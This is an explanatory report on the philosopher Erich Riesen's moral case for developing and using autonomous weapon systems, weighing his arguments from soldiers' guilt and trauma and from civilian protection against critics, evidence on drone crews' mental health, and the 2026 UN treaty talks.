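# Erich Riesen's Moral Case for Developing Autonomous Weapon Systems

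## What Riesen argues and the ban he opposes

The philosopher Erich Riesen argues that states have strong moral reasons to keep developing autonomous weapon systems (AWS), and to use them if they prove reliable. An AWS is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Riesen's first reason is that these weapons would spare a state's own soldiers guilt, trauma and death. His second is that they could better protect civilians and enemy soldiers, because a machine has no life of its own to protect and commanders can hold it to stricter limits than they could fairly impose on a frightened soldier. Riesen directs the argument at campaigners and governments that want a treaty banning these weapons.

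Riesen received his doctorate from the University of Colorado, Boulder, in 2022 under the ethicist David Boonin and taught at Fort Lewis College. He then became a postdoctoral fellow at Texas A&M University, where he worked with Martin Peterson on the ethics of technology. Texas A&M's page *Erich Riesen* lists him as teaching there in spring 2025. He first presented his argument for autonomous weapons in January 2021, before finishing his doctorate, at a conference of the American Philosophical Association (APA). In February 2022 he published a summary, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. The full article, whose title adds "and Use" after "Development", came out in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2022.

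### Weapons, loops and the rules of war

Military writers often describe an engagement as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Riesen notes that in much modern weaponry, machines already observe, orient and act, while a person "in the loop" decides whom to attack. Drones work this way; in this report, the word means aircraft flown remotely by a crew who make every decision to fire. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon can complete all four steps alone but someone supervises and can stop it. Riesen's example is the US Navy's Aegis combat system in Auto-Special mode. People are "out of the loop" when the weapon, once activated, needs neither a supervisor nor a communications link. Israel's Harpy can operate this way in at least one of its settings, in which it loiters over a limited area and attacks enemy radars it finds there, but does not target people.

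The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses "autonomous" to mean able to designate and engage a target after being given a task, without implying free will or moral agency. Riesen agrees, and holds that autonomous weapons take their goals from people, operate within narrow limits, and cannot commit war crimes, though they can malfunction or make mistakes.

The argument also relies on some rules of war, and on the prior question of whether a state is right to fight at all, in which case philosophers call its war just. The rules for how forces fight are separate from that question and bind both sides, including the side that should never have gone to war.

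Distinction forbids attacks on civilians. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so an AWS would have to recognise surrender as well as tell a soldier from a farmer. Proportionality permits an attack that will kill civilians as a side effect if the expected harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage. The same number of expected deaths might be acceptable in an attack on a command post but excessive in an attack on one truck. Necessity forbids needless injury. Riesen draws on a related requirement in just war theory that an army use nonlethal means where these would achieve its objective without unnecessary risk to its own soldiers.

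Rules such as the principle of distinction more readily limit how forces use a weapon than prohibit a whole class of weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how commanders may deploy AWS, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems. That rules out one legal argument for a ban, though campaigners have others.

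Riesen's case for using AWS, as opposed to developing them, requires that the weapons obey the laws of war at least as well, on average, as weapons whose targets a human chooses. If drone crews wrongly hit civilians in four strikes out of a hundred, an AWS with the same record on comparable missions would pass. Riesen says explicitly that this part of his case does not need machines to outperform people. The abstract of the journal article, on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, gives a different requirement, that the weapons must "reliably adhere to the laws of war". Human crews might do badly on average, in which case an AWS could match them without reliably adhering to those laws.

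An average can also hide the settings where a weapon does worse than drone crews. It could outperform them in open desert, do worse in towns, and still match them overall. Riesen's remarks on blame suggest a partial answer, because he holds a commander morally to blame for knowingly releasing an AWS in a situation it wasn't designed for and so killing innocent people. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults critics of AWS for treating reliability as a simple measure. The same criticism applies equally to a supporter who makes reliability the condition of use.

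### Strawser's argument for drones

Riesen builds on a defence of drones that the philosopher Bradley J. Strawser published in 2010. Spears, guns, tanks and aircraft each moved soldiers further from harm, and Strawser, as Riesen summarises him, holds that a single principle justifies all of them.

1. A state and its agents should avoid exposing their own soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. This is the Principle of Unnecessary Risk (PUR).
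2. A drone crew sits far from the fighting, so a drone removes a lethal risk that the pilot of a crewed aircraft would face.
3. In some just military action, the military could use drones in place of crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability.
4. In that action, therefore, the military has an ethical obligation to use drones.

The duty to use drones holds whatever equipment the enemy has, so a state doesn't have to face the same danger as its opponent. But if drones were markedly worse at the task, the risk to pilots would no longer be unnecessary and the duty would lapse. The duty also applies only to just actions, so PUR gives a government no reason to make an unjust war safer for its own forces.

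The argument for replacing crewed aircraft with drones also seems to yield a duty to replace drones with AWS, which would hand targeting to machines. Strawser anticipated this. He replied that PUR is a strong moral principle but that sufficiently strong reasons can override it, and that the principled objections to AWS are strong enough. Riesen takes up one of these objections, that such weapons lack moral judgement.

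Riesen raises another difficulty with using PUR to justify AWS. A drone crew in a Nevada bunker is already about as safe from enemy fire as a combatant can be, so taking the crew out of the loop would save few lives, if any. Replacing infantry would save more, but remotely controlled ground vehicles could presumably save many of those lives too. If only lethal risk counts, the gain from moving beyond drones is small, and even a modest objection could outweigh it. Riesen therefore proposes an Extended Principle of Unnecessary Risk (EPUR), which covers moral and psychological risk as well as lethal risk.

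### What exactly he claims

Much of Riesen's case is conditional. He says that anyone who accepts Strawser's argument for drones ought to accept his own extension of it to AWS. He therefore does not have to defend drones from scratch or answer objections that apply equally to them. One such objection is that safer wars tempt governments to fight more often.

The conditional gives no reason to develop autonomous weapons to someone who already thinks drone warfare is wrong. It also does not hold by logic alone. Someone could accept that a state must not waste its soldiers' lives but deny that it owes them comparable protection from guilt. Someone could also accept the extended principle and still agree with Strawser that the objections outweigh it. Riesen therefore has to argue for the extension and against the objections, and he attempts both in his summary.

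Riesen limits his thesis in several ways. The reasons he gives are prima facie, meaning that they are real moral reasons but stronger opposing reasons can outweigh them. They concern weapons for just wars. The reasons for using AWS, though not those for researching them, apply only to weapons that meet the reliability condition. He sets aside arms races, economic cost and relative military strength, and says he is not offering an all-things-considered judgement in favour of using AWS.

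According to one sentence of the summary, states are "obligated to deploy technologically sophisticated AWS", which seems to abandon this caution. But Riesen uses "technologically sophisticated" for weapons that meet the reliability condition, so the sentence doesn't cover any that fall short of it. The text is consistent if "obligated" refers to what the journal abstract calls "two strong, prima facie obligations", which weightier reasons can override. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should still stop on the way to help at a car crash, because helping outweighs the promise, even though the promise still counts. Strawser uses the word in the same way when he derives an obligation from PUR and then says that other reasons can override it.

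Two of Riesen's conclusions go beyond prima facie reasons. He says that Strawser and those who accept his arguments should favour developing AWS and, if engineers can solve the technical problems, eventually using them. He also says that "we shouldn't ban such weapons, at least not now". Both conclusions require weighing the reasons against AWS as well as the reasons for them. The first relies on his claim that Strawser's own objections fail. The second needs a broader claim, either that the known objections to AWS are too weak to justify a ban, or that nobody can yet tell and research should continue in the meantime. Riesen gives some support for each option. He answers a few objections, says it is a "hunch" that many others fail too, and adds that a ban would leave large moral gains unexplored.

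### Who wants a ban, and where the UN talks stand

The best-known advocate of a ban is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and now has more than 300 members (Stop Killer Robots, *About Us*). Human Rights Watch says in *Killer Robots* that it was a founding member. Shortly before Riesen wrote, the Campaign (2019) told UN delegates that states must prohibit weapons that select and engage targets by processing sensor data and do not allow "meaningful human control". The phrase means roughly that a person understands and can direct what the weapon attacks, where and when. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* that human rights organisations and a growing number of states want a wider ban, on any weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention.

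The coalition now asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate", and Stop Killer Robots (2025) singled out weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants similar prohibitions. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk would outlaw AWS that target people, by design or in practice, and systems whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

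A treaty on these lines would not ban everything that Riesen counts as an AWS. Aegis might need only regulation, since a supervisor can stop it. Harpy might also be exempt, unless the words "in practice" cover the crew beside the radar. Riesen and Türk disagree most directly about a weapon that hunts enemy infantry. Türk's rule would forbid it however well it complied with the laws of war, whereas Riesen thinks that good enough performance would give states a strong reason to deploy it. They are closer on unpredictable weapons, which would have difficulty meeting the reliability condition, although a system that nobody fully understands could still have an excellent record.

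States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that take decisions by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for opening negotiations on an agreement. By September, diplomats feared that the US and Russia would prevent a deal, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, nonetheless proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva launch negotiations in November. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

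The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia had objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the drafting from the pro-treaty side. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties will now elaborate an instrument whose legal status is unsettled, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028.

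In December 2026, the convention contains no ban on AWS, and states remain free to develop them. Riesen recommended this outcome, but his reasons do not explain it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the resistance of Russia and the United States to their wish for more freedom to develop such weapons, a motive close to the considerations of military advantage that he set aside. Pressure for a treaty has not eased. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026) urged the UN Security Council to keep the conduct of hostilities under human control, in *ICRC president*, a statement on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto.

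## Sparing soldiers guilt, trauma and death

Riesen objects on the Blog of the APA that Strawser "unfairly stacks the deck against AWS" by considering only lethal risk. He argues that depression, anxiety, guilt and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) also harm soldiers severely. He argues from the extended principle, EPUR, as follows.

1. A state should spare its own soldiers any moral, psychological or lethal risk that is unnecessary.
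2. Deploying AWS that meet the reliability condition would reduce these risks.
3. No other feasible means would reduce them as far.
4. A state therefore has a strong moral reason to deploy such weapons in a just war.

Riesen extends the argument to weapons that don't exist yet. If a technology might seriously reduce these risks, a state has strong reasons to spend "some time and money" developing it. This requires much less than the argument for deployment, since a fair chance of success is enough.

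Autonomous weapons lower the lethal risk to soldiers because a destroyed robot is a financial loss rather than a death. Riesen expects psychological risk to fall because fewer people would make life-and-death decisions, whether on the ground or remotely. Moral risk is the risk of becoming culpable. A pilot who carelessly kills a family is culpable even if he feels no guilt, and Riesen holds that culpability is bad for the person who bears it, whether or not the law punishes them.

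Soldiers can also suffer distress when they are not culpable. The editorial in Ethics and Armed Forces' *Moral Injury* (2025) retells how a US Marine shot a twelve-year-old Afghan boy who was firing at him and his comrades during a firefight. Nobody could fault the Marine ethically or legally, but he could not get over it. An AWS in his place would have spared him the distress, but there was no culpability to spare him.

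### The commander and the panel

Riesen uses a thought experiment to show that moral risk matters even when nobody's life depends on it. The United States, fighting for just reasons, is considering a drone strike on a house containing a high-level terrorist, two other high-level targets and three civilians. No ground attack is possible, the strike would not endanger American troops, and the military will lose track of the targets once they leave. It has no reason to think they are an active threat to the United States.

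Under option A, one high-level commander decides. Under option B, a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four high-level commanders hears the case and decides by simple majority in a blind vote.

Riesen stipulates that the commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly, which rules out preferring the panel because eleven people might judge better than one. He then supposes that both would order the strike and be wrong to do so, since ethicists generally agree that the target did not justify killing three civilians. Whoever decided is culpable, and Riesen thinks it better to spread that culpability, and the guilt and distress that come with it, than to place it on one person. The panel makes no soldier physically safer, so if he is right, a principle that counts only lethal risk is incomplete.

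Riesen argues that spreading culpability among more people is better even if the total stays the same, because its badness grows faster than the amount one person bears but only in proportion to the number of people who bear it. He compares it with pain, which he says becomes disproportionately worse as it intensifies, so a hundred people feeling one unit each is better than one person feeling a hundred.

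He gives no formula, so the numbers below are illustrative. In this example, a lone commander would bear 11 units of culpability for the wrongful strike.

| Assumption | Badness with one commander | Badness with a panel of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Badness is the square of a person's culpability, and the panel divides the 11 units equally | 11² = 121 | 11 × 1² = 11 |
| Badness simply equals culpability, and the panel divides the 11 units equally | 11 | 11 × 1 = 11 |
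| Badness is the square of a person's culpability, and every panel member bears all 11 units | 11² = 121 | 11 × 11² = 1,331 |

The panel's advantage disappears if badness rises linearly with culpability, and it reverses if each member is as culpable as the commander would have been. But Riesen doesn't need culpability to be divided perfectly equally. If badness is the square of culpability, the panel is still better as long as each member bears less than about 3.3 units, or 30 per cent of the commander's culpability.

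Whether culpability divides among several people depends on the kind of wrong. If two people agree to push a man off a bridge and do it together, each is a murderer, and neither is less guilty because the other helped. Panel members who knowingly vote to kill three civilians seem similar, especially if the vote is six to five, when any one of the six could have stopped the strike. Blame for an oversight divides more easily. An engineer who missed a fault that twenty colleagues also missed may well deserve less blame than someone who had sole charge of the test. Dividing blame is therefore more plausible for the designers of an AWS than for the panel Riesen uses to introduce the idea.

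Riesen's comparison of culpability with pain also has a weakness. He explains the steep rise in the badness of pain by its effect on well-being, but a culpable person may feel nothing. A steep rise is easier to believe for guilt and distress, which people do feel, but those belong under psychological risk. He only proposes that culpability follows the same pattern.

### Can a state spread blame without autonomy?

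The panel votes on an ordinary drone strike, in which people choose the target and a crew fires. If the example shows that spreading culpability is good, it also shows a way to do it without AWS, which counts against the premise that no other feasible means would do as much. Riesen does not discuss this difficulty, but he has several possible answers.

Panels are too slow for some situations, as Riesen could point out. Eleven people have no time to debate whether to shoot at a vehicle that comes round a corner firing. But they can debate whether to strike a house that a drone has been circling all afternoon, so panels could still be used for deliberate strikes like the one in his own example.

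Riesen could also appeal to his claim, elsewhere in the summary, that diffused responsibility won't affect how an AWS behaves, whereas a drone pilot who bears less responsibility might kill unjustly more often. But people decide how thoroughly to test an AWS and where to release it, and they too could become careless if they bear only a small share of the blame.

A better answer is that a panel doesn't help the crew much. Someone must still follow the people in the house, fire, and watch what happens to them. Unlike a panel, an AWS could take over that work. On lethal risk, Riesen could add that remotely controlled vehicles need a radio link, which an enemy may jam, and fully autonomous weapons don't. These answers give autonomy an advantage, but a smaller one than the panel case suggests. EPUR condemns only unnecessary risk, so every other measure that reduces risk leaves less for AWS to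 remove. How much suffering AWS could spare drone crews depends on how badly those crews suffer now.

### The mental health of drone crews

In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber published the first comparison of diagnosis rates, in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*. They counted new cases of twelve mental health outcomes from October 2003 to December 2011 in the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The outcomes included diagnoses, such as depression, and reasons for counselling, such as trouble with a partner.

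The drone pilots had 25.0 cases per 1,000 person-years and the other pilots had 15.9, where one person-year is one pilot followed for one year. However, more of the drone pilots had long service, three or more deployments and earlier mental health problems. After Otto and Webber adjusted for these differences and for age, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), which is not a statistically significant difference.

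PTSD was too rare in the records for a useful comparison, with 3 cases among the drone pilots and 20 among the others. The two groups also overlapped in experience, since most of the 709 drone pilots had earlier deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft. Only 82 had flown nothing but drones and had never deployed. Pilots also have a motive to hide symptoms, because the Air Force grounds those who receive a mental health diagnosis. They typically have to stay free of symptoms and medication for six months to a year before applying to fly again.

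In a reply to a reader, Riesen makes a different comparison, writing that drone pilots "can get PTSD at rates as high as troops on the ground". This claim had appeared in the press for years. *Stress among UAV Operators* (2014) cites a February 2013 New York Times report that drone pilots had PTSD rates similar to those of traditional combatants, but found little scientific evidence for any comparison with ground forces.

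Later figures mostly go against him. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) reports a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 per cent reported a pattern of moderate to extreme PTSD symptoms, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of military personnel returning from deployment. It also gives a rate of about 1 per cent in drone operators' medical records, so records like those Otto and Webber used may miss a good deal of distress. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found average depression and anxiety scores below the diagnostic cut-offs among 41 Israeli operators.

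Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022) provide the most direct check in *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*. After adjustment, enlisted Army drone operators were 34 per cent less likely over time to be diagnosed with PTSD than other servicemembers. They were also 35 per cent less likely to be screened for it, so some of the gap in diagnoses may come from less frequent screening. Among those who took the screening questionnaire, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The comparison group also included many servicemembers who never saw combat.

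Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) agree with Riesen in one passage of *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, where they write that PTSD among drone operators is comparable to that of some combat troops and sometimes exceeds it. But the figure they cite from Nelson and colleagues is 8.2 per cent within two years, which they say is lower than the typical 10 to 18 per cent for deployed combat troops. Some drone pilots do develop PTSD, but the evidence does not support the claim that they generally do so as often as soldiers on the ground.

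Riesen can give up that claim and keep his argument, which requires only that drone crews suffer some avoidable harm, and they do. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, studied 715 drone personnel who had been exposed in real time to at least one traumatic event, and found that 6.15 per cent met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The number of events in which bystanders died was a significant predictor, and people who worked 51 hours or more had greater odds of meeting the criteria.

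A state can shorten working hours without changing its weapons, which is another small problem for the third premise. The other risk factor, bystander deaths, is harder to deal with. But an AWS that obeyed the laws of war only as well as drones do would presumably kill bystanders about as often, and anyone who had to watch would still see them die.

### Moral injury and the people who launch the weapon

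PTSD diagnoses also miss part of what Riesen cares about. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Clinicians associate PTSD with fear, a heightened startle response and flashbacks, and moral injury more with sorrow, regret, shame and alienation, though the two overlap. In the same issue of Ethics and Armed Forces, Peter Zimmermann and Jörg Ahrens cite findings that 40 to 60 per cent of American soldiers deployed overseas reported potentially morally injurious events. Xue and colleagues point out that drone operators who never face danger themselves often don't meet the diagnostic requirement for PTSD. Operators could therefore have a low PTSD rate and still suffer a good deal of moral injury.

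That possibility helps Riesen against Strawser. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* argues that if operators risk moral injury, the case for sending drones instead of troops to avoid risk is weaker, and it treats this as a possible further reason to restrain drone violence. Riesen would treat it as a reason to take the crew out of the decision.

The US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander doubts that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers guilt. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) argues that people who fight alongside these weapons may become morally "enmeshed" with them and feel responsible for what the machines do. He starts from the sociologist Bruno Latour's view that a person using a tool forms a single acting unit with it. Alexander observes that a Marine doesn't blame the rifle, although nobody controls a bullet once it has left the barrel. Likewise, an officer may feel responsible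 for what a Marine under his command did out of his sight.

Alexander's most concrete evidence concerns bomb disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named them, held something like funerals for them, asked for the same robot back from repair, and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect them. Alexander also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt no remorse. An operator whose AWS wrongly kills a civilian could be in the same position.

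None of this shows how often such distress would occur, and Alexander calls his article a theoretical exploration. The bomb disposal robots weren't choosing people to kill, and affection for a machine is different from guilt over its victims. The lorry driver is a more useful comparison because he suffers without being culpable. Reducing the operator's culpability, as Riesen proposes, might therefore leave much of the operator's suffering. Riesen can reply that one operator would do the work of many soldiers, so fewer people would be exposed. But that operator might launch a swarm and watch far more deaths than any single drone crew sees today.

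Existing data cannot settle the matter. According to Alexander, the only information on new military technology and moral distress comes from drone crews, who both watch and decide whether to strike. An AWS operator might only watch, or do neither. The nearest comparison is with drone crews who only carry out surveillance. Xue and colleagues report that strike crews show significantly more guilt, shame and rumination than surveillance crews, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ much. This gives Riesen some support, since it suggests that handing over the decision to kill relieves guilt in particular. It also suggests that watching does harm of its own, which autonomy removes only if nobody has to watch. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the US defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered a study of PTSD, moral injury and burnout among remote crews,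 which should provide more evidence.

### What soldiers might lose

Even if AWS prevented moral injury, they might damage soldiers' character in another way. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar consider this possibility in *A Taste of Armageddon*, published in 2022 in the same volume of the *Journal of Military Ethics* as Riesen's article. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character that just societies are committed to preventing, and ask whether armed forces must therefore replace soldiers with machines. They weigh moral injury against moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. For example, an officer who never has to decide whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths may become worse at deciding. Alexander counts Cappuccio and colleagues among those who think replacing soldiers is ethically imperative, but in their abstract they are more guarded and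 write of "problematic trade-offs".

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, puts the worry more strongly. He sees many military rules as virtues that soldiers acquire through repeated practice, and expects the armed forces to gradually lose them once machines take over that practice. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether deskilling is a suitable way to judge these weapons, partly because those who use it conflate "the warrior" with "the soldier", when most soldiers never make the decisions that critics fear losing to machines.

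Riesen has particular reason to take deskilling seriously, because on his account an AWS carries out moral judgements that people made beforehand, such as how much collateral damage to accept, and those people need to judge well. They would lose this skill slowly, so early trials of a weapon could go well while the officers who set its limits were getting worse at making these judgements. Training might prevent this. Alexander recommends more ethical instruction for people who use AWS. Exercises with realistic dilemmas would let officers practise without harming anyone, although nobody knows whether practice without real stakes is enough.

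### The guilt of designers

A reader of Riesen's summary suggested that AWS might only shift suffering from soldiers to the people who build the weapons. Some people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the reader wrote, later felt guilty even though they hadn't known what they were building.

Riesen accepts that a great moral and legal burden would fall on the companies. As he understands it, the law now shields defence contractors from liability, and he thinks this would have to change. But many people would share the blame for a faulty weapon, so each would bear less. He has a "hunch" that sharing responsibility also helps protect people from PTSD, and he expects people further from the unjustified killing to be at less risk of psychological harm. He adds that fewer eighteen-year-olds would kill people at close range and deal with the consequences alone.

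The remark about drone pilots and ground troops, from this same reply, is hard to reconcile with what he says about distance. If drone crews suffered as much as infantry, distance would protect nobody, including designers. If they suffer less, as most of the studies suggest, distance probably does help, but drones already provide much of that benefit, which leaves less for AWS to add. Riesen might answer that he doesn't mean physical distance. Alexander recounts that a former commander at the Nevada base where crews fly many of these missions told an interviewer that the fighting is "18 inches away", on the screen. An engineer, by contrast, neither sees nor chooses a particular victim, which could well make guilt less likely.

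Soldiers who use autonomous weapons could still feel guilt. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, describes the immense guilt of Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. One case is little evidence of how common such guilt is, but it shows that people don't always feel guilt in proportion to their share in an act.

Riesen also replies that even if AWS only shifted responsibility and nobody suffered less, they would shift it in the right direction, from young soldiers to commanding officers, contractors and international bodies. This argument from fairness is reasonable where those people made the decisions that led to the death. But EPUR covers only a state's own soldiers, so taken literally it would count blame moved from a soldier to a civilian engineer as pure gain. Riesen cares about moral risk because he thinks culpability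 is bad for whoever bears it, so he has to count the engineer's share as well.

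## Sparing civilians and enemy soldiers

EPUR covers only harm to a state's own soldiers. Riesen's second argument on the Blog of the APA concerns harm to civilians and enemy soldiers, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Losing a machine costs money but has no direct moral cost, because a machine has no life that could go well or badly.
2. A machine can therefore take risks that an army could not fairly demand of a soldier. It can wait, move closer and hold its fire until the target is more certain.
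3. Just war theory requires armies to use nonlethal weapons where these achieve the objective without unnecessary risk to their soldiers.
4. Soldiers can rarely use nonlethal force without serious danger to themselves, so they may usually kill.
5. Machines remove much of that danger, so armies that had them would have to use nonlethal force more often.
6. States therefore have a strong moral reason to develop such machines and, if they work, to use them.

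Riesen expects autonomous weapons to make an existing duty to spare enemy soldiers apply more often. He does not ask armies to value enemy lives more than they already should. Suppose two armed men are hiding in a farmhouse. Infantry may fire from outside because they might die if they went in to arrest the men. An army that could send in a robot would not have that justification.

Autonomous weapons can spare civilians because they can be held to a higher standard of certainty than soldiers before firing. In a simplified example, killing a civilian by mistake counts as 10 units of harm. Failing to fire at a real enemy counts as 5 units for a soldier, who may then be shot, but only 1 for a machine. If *p* is the probability that the target is an enemy, firing does less expected harm than waiting when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 5*p* for the soldier, or less than *p* for the machine. The soldier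 may therefore fire when *p* is above about 67 per cent, while the machine may fire only when it is above about 91 per cent.

The stricter limit protects civilians only if the machine's estimates are accurate. If it is wrong half the time when it calculates 95 per cent certainty, it will meet the limit and still kill civilians. Caution can also endanger people who depend on the machine, such as a patrol that needs covering fire. A commander with only a few expensive robots may order them to protect themselves after all.

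### A machine that attacks weapons

Riesen's example comes from the engineer John S. Canning, who proposed in 2009 that machines should target weapons instead of people. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood quotes Canning's description of a "dream machine" that would take the rifle from an enemy soldier's hands, cut it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, give back the pieces and wish him a nice day.

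Mistakes by such a machine would do less harm. Riesen has in mind civilians who keep guns for protection and whom frightened soldiers might take for fighters. If the machine made the same mistake, they would lose their guns rather than their lives. Its task would also be easier, since it would need to recognise a rifle but not work out whose side the owner was on.

Attacking weapons rather than people works less well at a distance. A missile that destroys a tank will probably kill the crew too. To spare the owner of a rifle, the machine has to get within reach of someone who may be shooting at it, and a soldier who loses one rifle can often find another. Wood liked the proposal but thought it was probably decades away, so it supports doing research rather than deploying anything now.

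### Why drones benefit equally

This argument favours sending machines instead of people, whether or not a human chooses the targets. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable as an autonomous one, and its operator is in no more danger if the robot waits. Riesen accepts that the argument supports drones and other remotely controlled vehicles as much as AWS.

Riesen therefore uses EPUR to choose between an AWS and a drone that can operate with the same restraint. If the AWS also spares a crew guilt and trauma, it is better. Leaving other objections aside, he concludes that AWS are morally superior to remotely controlled vehicles when both are lethal or both are nonlethal.

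This ranking doesn't compare a nonlethal drone with a lethal AWS. The drone would spare enemy lives, but its crew could suffer distress that using the AWS would avoid. It is hard to believe that avoiding this distress could justify killing people whom the crew could have disarmed.

The second argument also weakens the first. Drone crews suffer partly because they kill people and watch them die. A crew that destroyed rifles instead of killing people would have much less to feel guilty about, so replacing it with an autonomous weapon would do less good. Riesen could reply that nonlethal weapons sometimes kill and that their operators would still face some moral risk. But the better nonlethal drones become, the less EPUR supports autonomy.

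### Arkin's stronger claim

Riesen takes the point about acting conservatively from Arkin's 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which claims much more. Arkin is convinced that robots can behave more ethically than human soldiers, although not perfectly. He expects them to have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no anger or fear. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a suspected factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

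AWS would have an advantage over drones because they would not act out of anger, as the person who decides when a drone fires might. Riesen could have used this advantage to argue that AWS would protect civilians better than drones, but he would then have had to defend Arkin's claim that machines can outperform people.

Arkin cites a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) as evidence of how badly people behave. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and a group of Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* describes it as the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics. About 10 per cent of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily. More than a third would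 allow torture to save a comrade, and 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Admitted harming noncombatants when it was not necessary | 4% | 7% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

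Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels, and losing a team member was also associated with more violations. The troops reported their own conduct, so the true rates of misconduct may well be higher. The survey shows room for improvement, but it doesn't show whether machines would do better. It also covers troops on the ground, whereas Riesen compares autonomous weapons with weapons such as drones. Replacing infantry with drones might prevent much of this misconduct without making the weapons autonomous.

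Arkin is more cautious about timing in a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He thinks engineers can eventually build machines that outperform soldiers, particularly in narrow and well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He opposes an outright ban on research but supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

The argument from EPUR works if an AWS kills no more civilians than a drone would, because then nobody outside the army is worse off and the benefit to the crew is enough to favour the AWS. The second argument is that AWS would substantially reduce civilian deaths, so they must do better than the forces they replace. For this argument to work, they have to improve on soldiers who fire early because they are afraid, but not on drone crews.

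### Wood's necessity objection

Wood argues that the advantages claimed for lethal AWS are the best reason not to build them. He addresses Arkin and other defenders, and does not mention Riesen. For the sake of argument, he grants their claims that the machines aim better than people, process information faster, feel no anger and can take more risks. He then asks why such a machine would need to kill.

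An army usually wins by making enemy soldiers unable to fight, which does not require killing them. Wood argues that if a machine can walk up to a soldier and shoot him accurately in the leg, killing him adds no significant military advantage. Lethal force by such a machine would therefore breach the principle of necessity, which makes it morally wrong.

Wood thinks it would probably be illegal too. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". States banned exploding bullets in 1868 and expanding bullets in 1899 for similar reasons. These rules apply to the design of weapons, and Wood insists that an AWS is a weapon and not a soldier. They forbid a weapon designed to make death certain when wounding would work as well, though they don't require a rifleman to aim at an enemy's legs.

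Riesen extends the argument to insurgents. If a state regards them as criminals, it should try to arrest them and put them on trial. If it regards them as ordinary combatants, the argument about enemy soldiers applies to them. Machines are also more likely to mistake civilians for fighters in wars against insurgents, which is another reason to avoid killing.

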